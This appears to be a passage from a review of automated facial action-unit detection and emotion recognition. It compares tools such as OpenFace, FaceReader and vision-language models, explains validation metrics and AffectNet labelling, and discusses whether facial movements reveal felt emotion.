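Many recent detectors use transformers, networks that can relate any part of their input to any other. Li and colleagues start from CLIP, a pair of transformers trained to match pictures with text. Their system takes in 16 frames of video and compares the middle one with the FACS manual's descriptions of the action units. It gives a unit a higher score the more closely the frame matches that unit's description.

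The system also learns from a second collection, made up of film clips labeled with emotions but not action units. Two tables of adjustable weights link each emotion to the units that FACS researchers associate with it. Training this way raised the average score on BP4D from 66.2 to 68.5, but the score for AU4 fell from 60.5 to 56.0.

This kind of training has a drawback that F1 doesn't measure. A detector that has learned to associate AU4 with anger may be more likely to report AU4 on a face that looks angry for other reasons. That would undo the separation of movement from meaning in FACS. A researcher who then found that AU4 predicts anger would partly be rediscovering the association the detector had learned. The same concern applies to OpenFace 3.0, which uses shared features for action units and emotion labels, and to the toolkit of Wu and colleagues, which can use predicted emotions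 to adjust its AU scores.

Some systems use language models without generating text. *AULLM++* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) detects action units in micro-expressions, which are faint, brief facial movements. The system compresses the video into a few vectors, some describing the picture and some describing which units tend to occur together. A language model processes these vectors, and a small classifier turns the result into a score for each unit. The language model stays unchanged during training, which helps because collections of micro-expressions are small.

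Others do produce text. In *Facial-R1*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) first trained a vision-language model on 300 written examples of facial analysis. They then trained it further by rewarding each answer with the F1 of its action units, plus one point for the right emotion and one for the right format. If the coder scored AUs 4 and 7 and the model lists 4, 7 and 23, precision is 2 ÷ 3 and recall is 1, so the F1 is 0.8. With the right emotion and format, the reward is 2.8.

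*Facial-R1* tested the trained model on eight benchmarks, including DISFA and BP4D, and reports better overall results than earlier methods. Its DISFA result is not strictly comparable with the scores in the table, because the paper filtered the dataset down to 87,192 frames.

Such a model can give a reason for its emotion label, such as that the woman looks annoyed because her brows are lowered. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers have judged these explanations by their accuracy, their plausibility or their similarity to a reference text. Those tests don't show whether the lowered brows influenced the label.

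## How well automated action-unit scores hold up in new settings

Developers mostly test their programs on the DISFA and BP4D datasets, which also supply much of the training data. Researchers who film video calls or patients work with different people, cameras and movements, and usually have no hand-coded scores to check the output against. Several teams have run the programs on such recordings and compared the results with human coders' scores or with readings from electrodes on the face. The programs usually detect smiles (AU12) fairly well but are much less consistent with lowered brows (AU4), which the "angry" label on the video call depends on.

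### Web video, posed expressions and conversation

Namba, Sato and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems*, ran three programs on about 315,000 hand-coded frames. The programs were OpenFace 2.0, AFAR (a free toolkit) and FaceReader 7 (a commercial program from the Dutch company Noldus). The frames came from 30 YouTube clips, nine young adults posing six emotions, and 96 people talking in groups of three strangers. The table gives AUC, on which guessing would score 0.5.

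| Units | Program | Web video | Posed | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tested | OpenFace 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| | AFAR | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| | FaceReader 7 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| AU12 | OpenFace 2.0 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| | AFAR | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| | FaceReader 7 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| AU4 | OpenFace 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| | AFAR | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| | FaceReader 7 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

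In conversation, AU12 was the only unit for which all three programs exceeded 0.80. Namba and colleagues write the same about the web videos, but in their table AFAR scored only 0.71 for AU12 on those videos.

OpenFace's AUC for AU4 (brow lowering) fell from 0.92 on posed faces to 0.60 in conversation. An AUC of 0.60 means that OpenFace would score a moment with lowered brows higher than one without only six times in ten. Some of the drop may come from the human coding used as the reference, since coders also disagree about faint brow movements in people who are talking.

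The differences between the three kinds of video were not statistically significant for OpenFace or AFAR, and Namba and colleagues take this as support for using the tools in new settings. But the test compared only 6 to 13 action units per collection, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The collections also covered different units. For the six units on which OpenFace could be tested in all three collections, its mean AUC was 0.77 on web video, 0.84 on posed faces and 0.74 in conversation.

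The team also ran OpenFace in its static mode, which leaves out person normalisation. On posed faces, this raised the mean AUC from 0.81 to 0.89, and the AUC for AU2 from 0.69 to 0.91. Someone who poses an expression may hold it for much of the clip, and the program can then treat it as the resting face. In conversation, normalisation helped with some units, such as AU1 (AUC 0.78 with it, 0.65 without). For AUs 4, 6, 7, 10, 12 and 14, the mode made almost no difference. The released program may therefore apply little normalisation to these units. If so, it is less likely to treat a long frown as part of the resting face than the published method implies.

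### Movements that the programs confuse

Namba and colleagues also looked for units that the programs tend to report together. For each pair, they calculated the bias as the correlation between the two units in the program's output minus their correlation in the human scores. If AU12 and AU14 had a correlation of 0.6 in the output but 0.1 in the human scores, the bias would be 0.5.

All three programs linked AU1 and AU2 too closely, with a bias above 0.45. In the web videos and conversations, people often raised one end of the eyebrow without the other. OpenFace and AFAR also tended to report AU14, the dimpler, alongside AUs 6, 10 and 12. A researcher who relied on their output might conclude that people tighten their lip corners when they smile, when the program had confused the two movements. FaceReader made the opposite error with some pairs, and often failed to report AU10 and AU12 together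 when both were present.

AU14 and AU23 (lip tightener) were among the hardest units to detect, with average AUCs of 0.58 and 0.56. Both tense the skin but hardly move the landmarks.

### Developers' comparisons and newer versions

Noldus' *8 reasons why FaceReader outperforms OpenFace* contradicts these results. It cites a comparison by VicarVision, the company that develops FaceReader, in which FaceReader agreed better with human coding.

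A developer also ran the largest recent comparison. In *Benchmarking Facial Action Coding at Scale*, Bishay (2026) tested AFFDEX 2.0, a commercial program sold by his employer, iMotions, on 7,805 hand-coded webcam videos of people watching advertisements. The mean AUC was 0.91 for AFFDEX, 0.72 for OpenFace 2.0 and 0.68 for LibreFace. AFFDEX may have had an advantage because the videos come from a collection that its original developer, Affectiva, helped build. Bishay also ranked frames by the free tools' intensity scores, which can lower their AUC because many frames can tie at exactly zero. Still, OpenFace's mean AUC matches the one Namba's team found for web video and for conversation.

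Wu and colleagues tested OpenFace 2.0 and 3.0 along with their own toolkit. On Aff-Wild2, version 2.0 had an F1 of 0.33 and version 3.0 had an F1 of 0.40. On CASME II, a collection of faint movements by people trying to keep a straight face, version 2.0 scored 0.19 and version 3.0 scored 0.07. Version 3.0 may not report some of the units in these averages, which would lower its scores. Low scores on CASME II are also hard to interpret because such limited movement lowers F1.

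### Why F1 depends on how often people move

Suppose a program detects AU4, the lowered brow, in 80% of the frames where it occurs and wrongly reports it in 10% of the frames where it doesn't. The table shows the results for 1,000 frames as AU4 becomes rarer.

| Frames with AU4 | Found | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Kappa | F1 if the program always reported AU4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
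| 50 | 40 | 95 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The program is equally good in every row. F1 falls because there are more frames in which it can raise a false alarm and fewer movements for it to find. With recall r, false-positive rate f and a share p of frames that contain the movement,

F1 = 2rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p) + p)

Common movements cause the opposite problem because they can inflate F1. A trained coder scored 100 photographs of posed expressions from *The Delaware Pain Database* (Mende-Siedlecki, Qu-Lee and colleagues, 2020) and found AU4 in 85. OpenFace detected it in 69 of those 85 and wrongly reported it in three others. Its F1 was 0.88, but its kappa was only 0.45. A program that reported AU4 in every photograph would have had an F1 of 0.92.

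Studies also differ in what they count as a movement. Namba and colleagues counted anything of trace intensity (A) or above, whereas the usual DISFA test treats a trace as absent. Some studies compare scores frame by frame and others clip by clip, and an action unit that appears in 5% of frames may appear in half the clips.

A study that reports F1 should therefore also report recall, the false-positive rate, and the share of frames or clips that contain each unit. Readers can then work out what F1 would be in recordings where the unit appears more or less often. AUC and balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of absences correctly identified) do not depend directly on how common a movement is, but they can be high even when most detections are wrong. Balanced accuracy is 0.85 in every row of the table, including the last, where 99 of 107 detections are false.

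### FaceReader on posed faces, pain and personal stories

Two teams tested FaceReader 7 on different kinds of expressions. Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss (2019), in *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*, used 480 clips of 80 people who copied photographs of standard emotional expressions, repeating each one until it was satisfactory. Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain*, used 400 five-second clips of 40 adults while a device heated the skin of the lower leg to 3°C above their pain threshold. The table gives F1 scores.

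| Action unit | Posed emotions | Heat pain |
|---|---|---|
| AU1, inner brow raiser | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| AU4, brow lowerer | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| AU6, cheek raiser | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| AU7, lid tightener | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| AU12, lip corner puller | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| AU14, dimpler | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| AU25, lips part | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Mean of 20 units | 0.63 | 0.32 |

Base rates explain some of these differences but not all. AU14 was rare in the posed clips, which helps to explain its F1 of 0.11. Its accuracy was 0.90, but a program that never reported AU14 would have reached 0.96. Base rates don't explain why F1 for AU6 fell from 0.75 in the posed clips to 0.25 in the pain clips, because coders scored AU6 more often in the pain clips, which should have raised F1. FaceReader detected only 15% of the cheek raises (AU6) in the pain clips.

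The pain study used favourable recordings, because Lautenbacher and colleagues chose people who faced the camera, did not wear glasses and reliably reacted to the heat. The two human coders agreed well, with an index of 0.87. Even so, FaceReader's mean recall was only 0.36, and the team concluded that it could at best assist a human coder. That coder would still have to find the roughly two thirds of movements that the program missed.

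FaceReader 9 uses newer, deep-learning methods. Noldus reports F1 scores of 0.78 and 0.76 for it on two sets of posed expressions. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) applied it to 3,541 clips in which Dutch speakers described pleasant experiences, such as pride or relief. A certified coder scored 264 of the clips without knowing which emotion each one showed. The clips lasted two to five seconds, and the coding took about 200 hours, or 45 minutes a clip.

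Only 10 of the 25 units reached the team's minimum F1 of 0.65: AUs 1, 2, 6, 7, 12, 17, 25, 26 and 43, and a head turn to the right (52). The team left the other 15 out of its analysis of positive emotions. One of these, AU4, may have scored lower because frowns were rare in these stories.

Some of the ten units may have passed too easily. A program that reported a unit in every clip would score above 0.65 if the unit was present in more than 48% of them. FaceReader detected nine of the ten in about half the clips or more, and parted lips in nearly all of them. But only one coder scored the clips, so some of FaceReader's apparent errors could be the coder's. Manokara and colleagues acknowledge that FaceReader may be better than their comparison suggests.

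### Comparison with muscle activity

Electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes on the skin to record when a muscle contracts, so it can check automated scores without relying on a human coder. In *Electromyographic Validation of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry Detection Using Automated Facial Action Coding*, Hsu and Sato (2023) recorded the muscle behind AU12 in 50 Japanese women while they watched someone smile or frown, live or on video, since people often slightly copy the expressions they see. For each three-second trial, the researchers compared the change in muscle activity with the change in AU12 scores from three programs.

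| Program | Correlation with muscle activity | Trials in which both changed in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| FaceReader 9 | 0.51 | 56% |
| Py-Feat 0.6 | 0.34 | 55% |
| OpenFace 2.2, all trials | 0.45 | 29% |
| OpenFace 2.2, without all-zero trials | 0.52 | 56% |

On single trials, the programs were little better than chance at telling whether the muscle had tensed or relaxed. The correlations are higher because they give more weight to large changes. Averaged over many trials, the scores from all three programs showed, as the electrodes had, that people copied a live smile more strongly than a recorded one.

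This is a hard test for a camera, because muscles can contract without visibly moving the skin. But some of the problems came from the software. In 45% of trials, OpenFace gave AU12 an intensity of zero throughout, although it had detected the face and its scores for other units looked normal. Running it again gave the same result. Its AU12 scores also drifted upwards while people watched frowns, which produced a difference between live and recorded frowns that the electrodes did not show.

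Without the all-zero trials, OpenFace had the highest F1 for detecting copied smiles, at 0.73. But it correctly recognised only 24% of the trials in which nobody had copied the smile. Copying occurred in about 61% of the remaining trials, so a program that reported copying in every one of them would have had an F1 of 0.75.

The programs also lagged behind muscle activity, by about 0.03 to 0.1 seconds for OpenFace, 0.07 to 0.13 for Py-Feat and 0.17 to 0.33 for FaceReader, whose output looked smoothed. These delays matter in a study of who smiles first, but hardly at all for counting smiles.

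Hsu and Sato could not validate scores for AU4 (brow lowering) because electrodes and tape on the brow hid the movement from the camera. The programs performed at chance level on this action unit. A fringe or a plaster could also hide the movement.

### Checking a tool on new recordings

Researchers cannot use these studies to predict how well a program will detect AU4 in a particular set of video calls. To find out, they have to code a sample of those calls by hand. Manokara and colleagues coded 7.5% of their material. In a study with 50 participants and five minutes of video each, the same share would be about 19 minutes. Coding it at Rosenberg's average rate would take about 31 hours, compared with 417 for the whole study.

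The sample should include many different people and enough examples of each movement. If it contains 25 separate frowns and the program finds 20 of them, recall is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly lie between 61% and 91%. With 100 frowns and the same recall, the range narrows to 71–87%. To find enough examples of a rare unit, the researcher can add clips in which the program gave it a high score. The sample also needs clips with low scores, since they will contain the movements the program missed. When calculating precision and recall, the researcher must then weight the clips so that high and low scores count in proportion to how often they occur in the full recordings. A second trained coder should score part of the sample, because the agreement between two coders is the most one can expect from a program.

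The researcher can also use the hand-coded sample to choose a threshold for each unit. AFFDEX ranked frames well for AU17 (chin raiser), with an AUC of 0.90, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.70 when Bishay used a threshold of 50% for every unit. With an AUC of 0.90, balanced accuracy can typically reach about 0.82 at the best threshold. In the earlier example with AU4 in 5% of frames, suppose a stricter threshold cuts recall from 80% to 60% and the false-positive rate from 10% to 1%. F1 then rises from 0.43 to 0.67. The researcher should choose thresholds using some of the people in the sample and test them on the others, or the results will look better than they are.

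Before looking at the main results, the researcher should decide how well a unit has to perform to be included. Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues used 100 hand-coded photographs to choose which units to include. They dropped AU10, although it is associated with pain, because its kappa was only 0.06. OpenFace reported it in 76 pictures and the human coder in 29. They also dropped AU25, which had a kappa of 0.90 but was equally common in pictures that did and did not look painful. They kept AUs 4, 6, 7, 9 and 45 and summed them into a pain score. This score correlated with observers' ratings of pain at 0.75 when it came from the human coder, but at 0.58 when it came from OpenFace. The units they kept had kappas of only 0.27 to 0.46, and a stricter minimum would have excluded AU6, which OpenFace reported twice as often as the coder did.

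Errors can also differ between the groups or conditions that a study compares. If a program reports false frowns mainly when people talk, and one group talks more, that group will seem to frown more. Checking error rates separately for each group or condition can reveal this. Researchers also need to recheck accuracy when the software is updated. Hsu and Sato first analysed their videos with an older version of Py-Feat, then switched to a newer version that detected copied smiles much better.

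If AU4 fails the check, the researcher can code it by hand or leave it out. A researcher who leaves it out cannot report whether people frowned.

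## Turning facial movements into emotion labels

FACS leaves interpretation to whoever uses the codes, so even accurate action-unit scores don't identify an emotion. A program can assign emotion labels using a table of rules or a classifier trained on labelled photographs. A user can also ask a vision-language model what a face expresses. Classifiers and vision-language models usually skip the action units.

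### Tables of action units and emotions

The best-known rules are associated with EMFACS, the selective form of FACS. Paul Ekman Group points out that EMFACS still produces FACS codes, which somebody has to translate into emotions afterwards. For this step, researchers use lists of prototypes, the combinations they regard as typical of each emotion. Wikipedia's article on FACS gives these:

| Combination | What the face does | Usual reading |
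|---|---|---|
| 1+2+5B+26 | Whole brows up, upper lids slightly raised, jaw dropped | Surprise |
| 1+2+4+5+7+20+26 | Brows up and drawn together, upper lids raised, lower lids tight, lips stretched, jaw dropped | Fear |
| 4+5+7+23 | Brows lowered, upper lids raised, lower lids and lips tight | Anger |
| 1+4+15 | Inner brows up and drawn together, lip corners down | Sadness |
| 9+15+17 | Nose wrinkled, lip corners down, chin raised | Disgust |
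| 6+12 | Cheeks raised, lip corners up | Happiness |

The combination of movements matters more than any single one. According to Noldus, AU1 can mean many things alone, but people typically associate it with sadness when AU4 and AU15 are also present. Similarly, lowered brows alone do not amount to anger. A program that followed this table strictly would have called the woman on the video call "angry" only if her face also showed AUs 5, 7 and 23.

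Suppose that later in the call she hears some unexpected news, and OpenFace 2.0 gives these intensities for one frame, with every other unit below 0.5:

| AU | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 20 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

If the program counts a unit as present at 1.0 or above, the face fits the rules for both surprise and fear, so the program needs a way to choose between them. Choosing the rule with more units gives fear, while choosing the rule whose units are stronger on average gives surprise (2.45 against 1.91). Raising the threshold to 1.5 also gives surprise, because AUs 4, 7 and 20 no longer count as present.

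The overlap comes from the table itself, since every unit in the surprise rule is also in the fear rule. Only AUs 4, 7 and 20 separate the two emotions, and software detects some of these poorly. OpenFace 2.0 agreed least with human coders on AU20. Some tools also omit units that the fear rule needs. In Wu and colleagues' toolkit, the models that detect whether a unit is present leave out AU20, and those that estimate intensity leave out AU7, so neither set can complete the rule alone.

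Researchers have also used rules to label photographs in bulk. *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017) describes an earlier collection, EmotioNet, whose developers ran an AU detector on about 900,000 web images and derived 23 emotion categories from the results. They labelled a face with AUs 1, 2, 12 and 25 "happily surprised", although it meets neither the happiness rule nor the surprise rule in the table above. The detector was about 80% accurate on images that people had coded. If it judged each unit correctly 80% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all four units right in 41% of images.

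### Learning from labelled photographs

A trained classifier needs many labelled faces instead of such a table. Mollahosseini and colleagues built AffectNet, one of the most widely used collections. They entered 1,250 search terms, such as "joyful girl" and "furious young lady", into three search engines in six languages and kept more than a million images with faces. Twelve annotators at the University of Denver then labelled 450,000 of them. To save money, only one person labelled each image.

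The search terms predicted the labels poorly. Annotators labelled 12% of the images from searches for angry faces as "anger" and 30% as "happy". They could not ask the people in the photographs what they felt, so the labels record perceived emotion, along with any biases the annotators had.

OpenFace 3.0 learned its eight emotion labels from AffectNet: neutral, happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, disgust, anger and contempt. Its network turns each face into eight probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce

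loss = −Σ wⱼyⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability the network gives to emotion j, yⱼ is the target and wⱼ is a weight that is larger for rarer emotions. AffectNet has 146,198 happy faces and 5,135 contemptuous ones, so on these counts a contemptuous face would weigh about 28 times as much as a happy one.

Hu and colleagues use label smoothing, which moves a little of the target from the annotator's chosen emotion to the others. With a smoothing factor of 0.1, a face labelled "anger" has a target of 0.9125 for anger and 0.0125 for each of the other seven emotions, instead of 1 and 0. This discourages the network from assigning a probability close to 1 to labels that another annotator might dispute.

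### What 60% accuracy means

Researchers usually test on 4,000 AffectNet images, 500 for each emotion. A program's answer counts as correct when it matches the annotator's label, so accuracy here means agreement with one person's impression.

| Source of the label | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 12.5% |
| DeepFace, tested by Wu and colleagues | 30% |
| OpenFace 3.0, tested by Wu and colleagues | 54% |
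| OpenFace 3.0, reported by Hu and colleagues | 60% |
| Best model that Hu and colleagues compared | 65% |
| Best published result that Wu and colleagues list | 65% |

OpenFace 3.0 may trail DDAMFN, the best model in Hu and colleagues' comparison, by less than five points. When they split the test images by head angle, DDAMFN scored 62.7% on nearly frontal faces and less on the others, so its overall score in that test must have been below 63%. On faces turned more than 45 degrees, OpenFace 3.0 scored slightly higher than DDAMFN, 58.6% against 57.4%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to OpenFace 3.0's training on gaze data, which includes many turned heads.

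Wu and colleagues measured OpenFace 3.0's accuracy at 55% on RAF-DB, another set of web photographs, but only 33% to 45% on three other collections. Two of those three leave out contempt, which should have made the task slightly easier.

The best results have hardly improved. *LaCoVL-FER* (2026), which combines landmarks with a vision-language model, reports 64.75% on the eight emotions and 68.14% when contempt is left out, so results for seven and eight categories should not be ranked together.

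Human disagreement helps to explain the plateau. Two annotators independently labelled 36,000 of the AffectNet images and agreed on 60.7%. But they had 11 options, including "none", "uncertain" and "non-face", so this figure isn't comparable with a program's score on eight emotions. A closer comparison can be calculated from the table of disagreements that Mollahosseini and colleagues published. Agreement is about 72% if we count only the images for which both annotators chose one of the eight emotions, and give each emotion equal weight. The best programs score about seven points lower.

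A program could score higher than that 72%. If 80% of annotators would call a certain face angry and 20% would call it disgusted, two random annotators would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a program that called it angry would agree with 80% of them.

People and programs also confuse the same emotions. When one annotator chose "fear", the other chose "surprise" 15% of the time, and when one chose "disgust", the other chose "anger" 13% of the time. *LaCoVL-FER* made most of its errors on these two pairs. The rules for fear and surprise also overlap, so the difficulty does not come only from how networks learn.

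None of the eight categories describes what the woman on the call was doing. Annotators were supposed to label focused, confused, bored or tired faces "none", but they rarely agreed on when to. When one annotator chose "none", the other did so only 10% of the time, and chose "anger" 17% of the time. The standard eight-emotion test drops the images labeled "none". A program trained on the remaining images has to give a concentrating face one of the eight labels, and "anger" is an obvious candidate.

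Wu and colleagues found that feeding action unit (AU) predictions into their best emotion classifier did not improve it, although AUs might be expected to help with such cases. The network had probably already extracted whatever was useful from the picture.

### Categories or scales

An alternative is to describe emotion with two numbers. Valence runs from −1 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant), and arousal from −1 (calm) to 1 (excited or agitated). The woman's frown might get a valence of −0.1 and an arousal of 0.2, which describes a mild expression without having to label it "anger". Scales can also record how strong an expression is. But they lose other distinctions, such as the one between fear and anger, which are both unpleasant and agitated.

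AffectNet has both kinds of label. Annotators picked a category and then clicked on a point in a circle, with valence on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical axis. The labelling software warned them if the point lay outside the region expected for the category. For "happy", valence had to be above 0 and arousal between −0.2 and 0.5. Annotators could override the warning, but it probably made the two kinds of label more consistent with each other.

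Two annotators' ratings correlated at 0.82 for valence but only at 0.57 for arousal. The annotators disagreed on whether arousal was positive or negative in a third of the images. Mollahosseini and colleagues suggest that it is hard to judge from a still picture how excited someone is.

Correlation ignores constant errors, so researchers often score programs with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

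CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

where ρ is the correlation, the σ values are the standard deviations of the two sets of ratings and the μ values are their means. Suppose a program's valence scores follow the annotators' perfectly but are always 0.3 too high, and both sets have a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation is 1, but the CCC is 0.18 ÷ 0.27 = 0.67.

### Asking a vision-language model

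General vision-language models can label a face without special training. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 11,072 images from four collections, including AffectNet and RAF-DB. Each model received a face and a list of possible emotions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall score, 61.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.2% and GPT-5 scored 23.2%. On AffectNet alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with 50.5%, well below the specialised classifiers' scores.

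Most models recognised happiness in over 70% of cases, but none scored above 21% on contempt. According to Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 failed mainly because it defaulted to "neutral" when a picture was blurry. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *TAG*, later tested some of the same models on the same collections, and their results make this hard to accept as a general verdict on GPT-5.

| Model | RAF-DB, Zhang | RAF-DB, Lin | AffectNet, Zhang | AffectNet, Lin |
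|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23% | 74% | 13% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 66% | 51% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 69% | 48% | 50% |

The Gemini scores are similar in both tests, while GPT-5 comes last in the first and about level with Gemini in the second. Something in the first set-up, such as the prompt or the way the images reached the model, must have lowered GPT-5's score. All three models are from 2025, so the figures are also a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

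Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of problem systematically in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*. They used a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits, which four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions from 0 (absent) to 7 (maximal). The benchmark's developers had asked models to write out their ratings, and concluded that on average the models did no better than guessing. But one of their prompts required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that found three had to invent 22 more. With that prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts only at chance level. With another prompt that set no number, it agreed with them almost as well as two experts agreed with each other.

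Hallmen and colleagues instead asked 11 freely available models one question per emotion, such as whether the face expressed anger. They ignored the written answer and calculated

P(yes) = probability of "yes" ÷ (probability of "yes" + probability of "no")

from the model's probabilities for its first word. This retains information that a written list discards. One model left elation out of its list for a portrait in which three of the four experts had seen some. Its P(yes) for elation was only 0.011, but that was higher than for 84% of the other portraits.

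To compare models with people, they used a weighted kappa, in which the penalty grows with the square of the difference, so that a rating three levels off counts nine times as much as a rating one level off. These are the averages for the five emotions on which the experts agreed most:

| Comparison | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Models' written ratings with one expert | 0.425 |
| One expert with another | 0.468 |
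| Models' P(yes) with one expert | 0.553 |
| Average of three experts with the fourth | 0.563 |

All 11 models agreed with an expert more closely than a second expert did, though only one significantly beat the average of three experts. For anger, however, the models' average agreement was slightly lower than the experts'. About half of the improvement came from asking about one emotion at a time, and half from reading the probability.

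The result depends on how P(yes), which lies between 0 and 1, is converted to the levels from 0 to 7. Hallmen and colleagues ranked the portraits by P(yes) and assigned the levels in the same proportions as the experts had. They fitted this conversion on half of the portraits and applied it to the other half. When they instead multiplied P(yes) by 7 and rounded, the kappa was 0.415, below the agreement between two experts. Anyone using the method on new material therefore needs some expert ratings first.

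It also helped much less on real faces. On 2,052 photographs of people posing six expressions, accuracy rose by three points on average, but it fell by about two when neutral faces were left out. That test scored only the most likely emotion, so it couldn't measure finer gradations. Agreement between the experts was also low, at 0.20 over all 40 emotions. They mostly disagreed with each other about emotions such as "interest" and "relief", which limits what a program's agreement with them can show.

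### Making a model cite action units

Vision-language models can also generate explanations for their labels, and developers have tried to make these explanations more reliable by using action units in training.

Yuan, Zeng and Shan (2023), in *Describe Your Facial Expressions by Linking Image Encoders and Large Language Models*, trained a model to write captions that connect movements to emotions. Few photographs have labels for both, so they trained one model to describe the movements and another to name the emotion. GPT-3.5, a language model, then merged the two descriptions. In one example, it received a list of movements along with "happiness and surprise", and attributed the raised brows to surprise and the tightened cheeks and lips to happiness. GPT-3.5 was not given the image, so the link between movement and emotion came from its general knowledge, which served much like a table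 of prototypes.

In *TAG*, the model has to draw up to three boxes on the face as evidence before it answers. Lin and colleagues first trained it on about 310,000 worked examples, then rewarded it for the right label, the right format and boxes that overlapped regions where an AU detector had found movement. They measured overlap as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If each box covers 4,000 pixels and they share 2,400, the overlap is 2,400 ÷ 5,600, or about 43%.

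| Training | Accuracy on RAF-DB | Overlap with AU regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | not measured |
| Worked examples without boxes | 87.0% | not measured |
| Worked examples with boxes | 89.0% | 46.7% |
| The same, plus rewards for label and format | 90.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus a reward for overlap | 92.8% | 60.2% |

Citing regions therefore improves accuracy modestly. Including boxes in the examples added two points on RAF-DB and about as much on two other collections, and the overlap reward added another 2.6. Most of the rise from 56.8% came simply from training on labelled faces. The final model averaged 83.8% over the three collections, compared with 83.7% for a specialised classifier that produces no explanations.

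In the fourth row, rewarding only the right answer made the labels more accurate but the evidence cited to explain them worse. The overlap reward corrects this, but it checks only where the boxes are, so a box counts if it overlaps with any active unit, even if the accompanying text describes a different movement.

A language model wrote the worked examples. When it chose a different label from the annotators, Lin and colleagues removed its choice from the options and asked again, until it matched the annotators. Some of the explanations may therefore justify an answer the model reached by elimination. A researcher could test whether lowered brows led to the label "angry" by editing the picture to raise the brows and checking whether the label changes.

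### Adding context, voice and body

Systems that try to infer a person's underlying state typically combine facial data with other signals and information about the situation, as Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026) note in *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*.

The invented figures for the woman's calls show why this can matter so much. The table gives the earlier result, followed by the results of applying Bayes' rule to the same scowl in two situations.

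| Situation | Angry before the scowl is considered | Scowls when angry | Scowls when not angry | Angry, given a scowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 5% | 30% | 10% | 14% |
| A colleague has just rejected her plan | 30% | 30% | 10% | 56% |
| A slide with tiny print has just appeared | 5% | 30% | 40% | 4% |

Reading the face more accurately could not separate the last two cases, because the face is the same in both. Her voice could also help. If a sharp tone is four times more likely when she is angry than when she is not, hearing one along with the scowl would raise the probability from 14% to 39%, provided that tone and scowl are otherwise unrelated.

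A system that won a 2015 competition combined information from the face and voice with heart activity and skin conductance, which changes with sweating. It used recordings from RECOLA, in which 46 people worked in pairs over a video link and six annotators rated their valence and arousal. Mollahosseini and colleagues list the system's correlations with these ratings as 0.62 for valence and 0.75 for arousal.

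The human annotators of AffectNet's still photographs showed the opposite pattern, agreeing much better on valence than on arousal. One plausible reason is that voice and heartbeat carry information about arousal that a photograph lacks. But RECOLA also differs from AffectNet in using video and different annotators, and the published correlations don't include a result for the face alone, so they don't show how much each signal added.

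More inputs do not guarantee a better label either. In the robot study, DeepFace's labels were too negative even with an object detector added. A system has to account for what an object or event means for the person. For example, someone bending over a half-built bird feeder is probably concentrating.

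## Whether facial movements reveal felt emotion

Even a program that labels faces exactly as observers would may be wrong about what people feel. Psychologists have studied the link between faces and felt emotion mainly by provoking emotions and recording people's facial movements. They find that people scowl more when they are angry, but that angry people usually don't scowl, and they disagree about how to interpret this.

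### What a frown means in each theory

According to Ekman's basic emotion theory, anger, fear and a few other emotions evolved, along with their typical facial expressions, to deal with recurring problems. Its supporters use the term "display rules" for the social norms that lead people to hide or change these expressions. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment that supports this idea. Fifty Japanese and American students watched stressful films, and the two groups showed a similar range of expressions. But when a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students masked their feelings with smiles, while the Americans' expressions stayed the same.

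Later supporters have loosened the theory. Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, in *Debate*, accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they also look for signals in the voice, gaze, posture and touch. In an article published alongside the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues, Cowen, Sauter, Tracy and Keltner describe dozens of emotions instead of six. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* argues that some emotions may have no facial expression because a visible one should evolve only if showing the emotion does more good than harm. Showing fear can warn one's children of a dangerous animal, but someone who feels envy may gain little by showing it.

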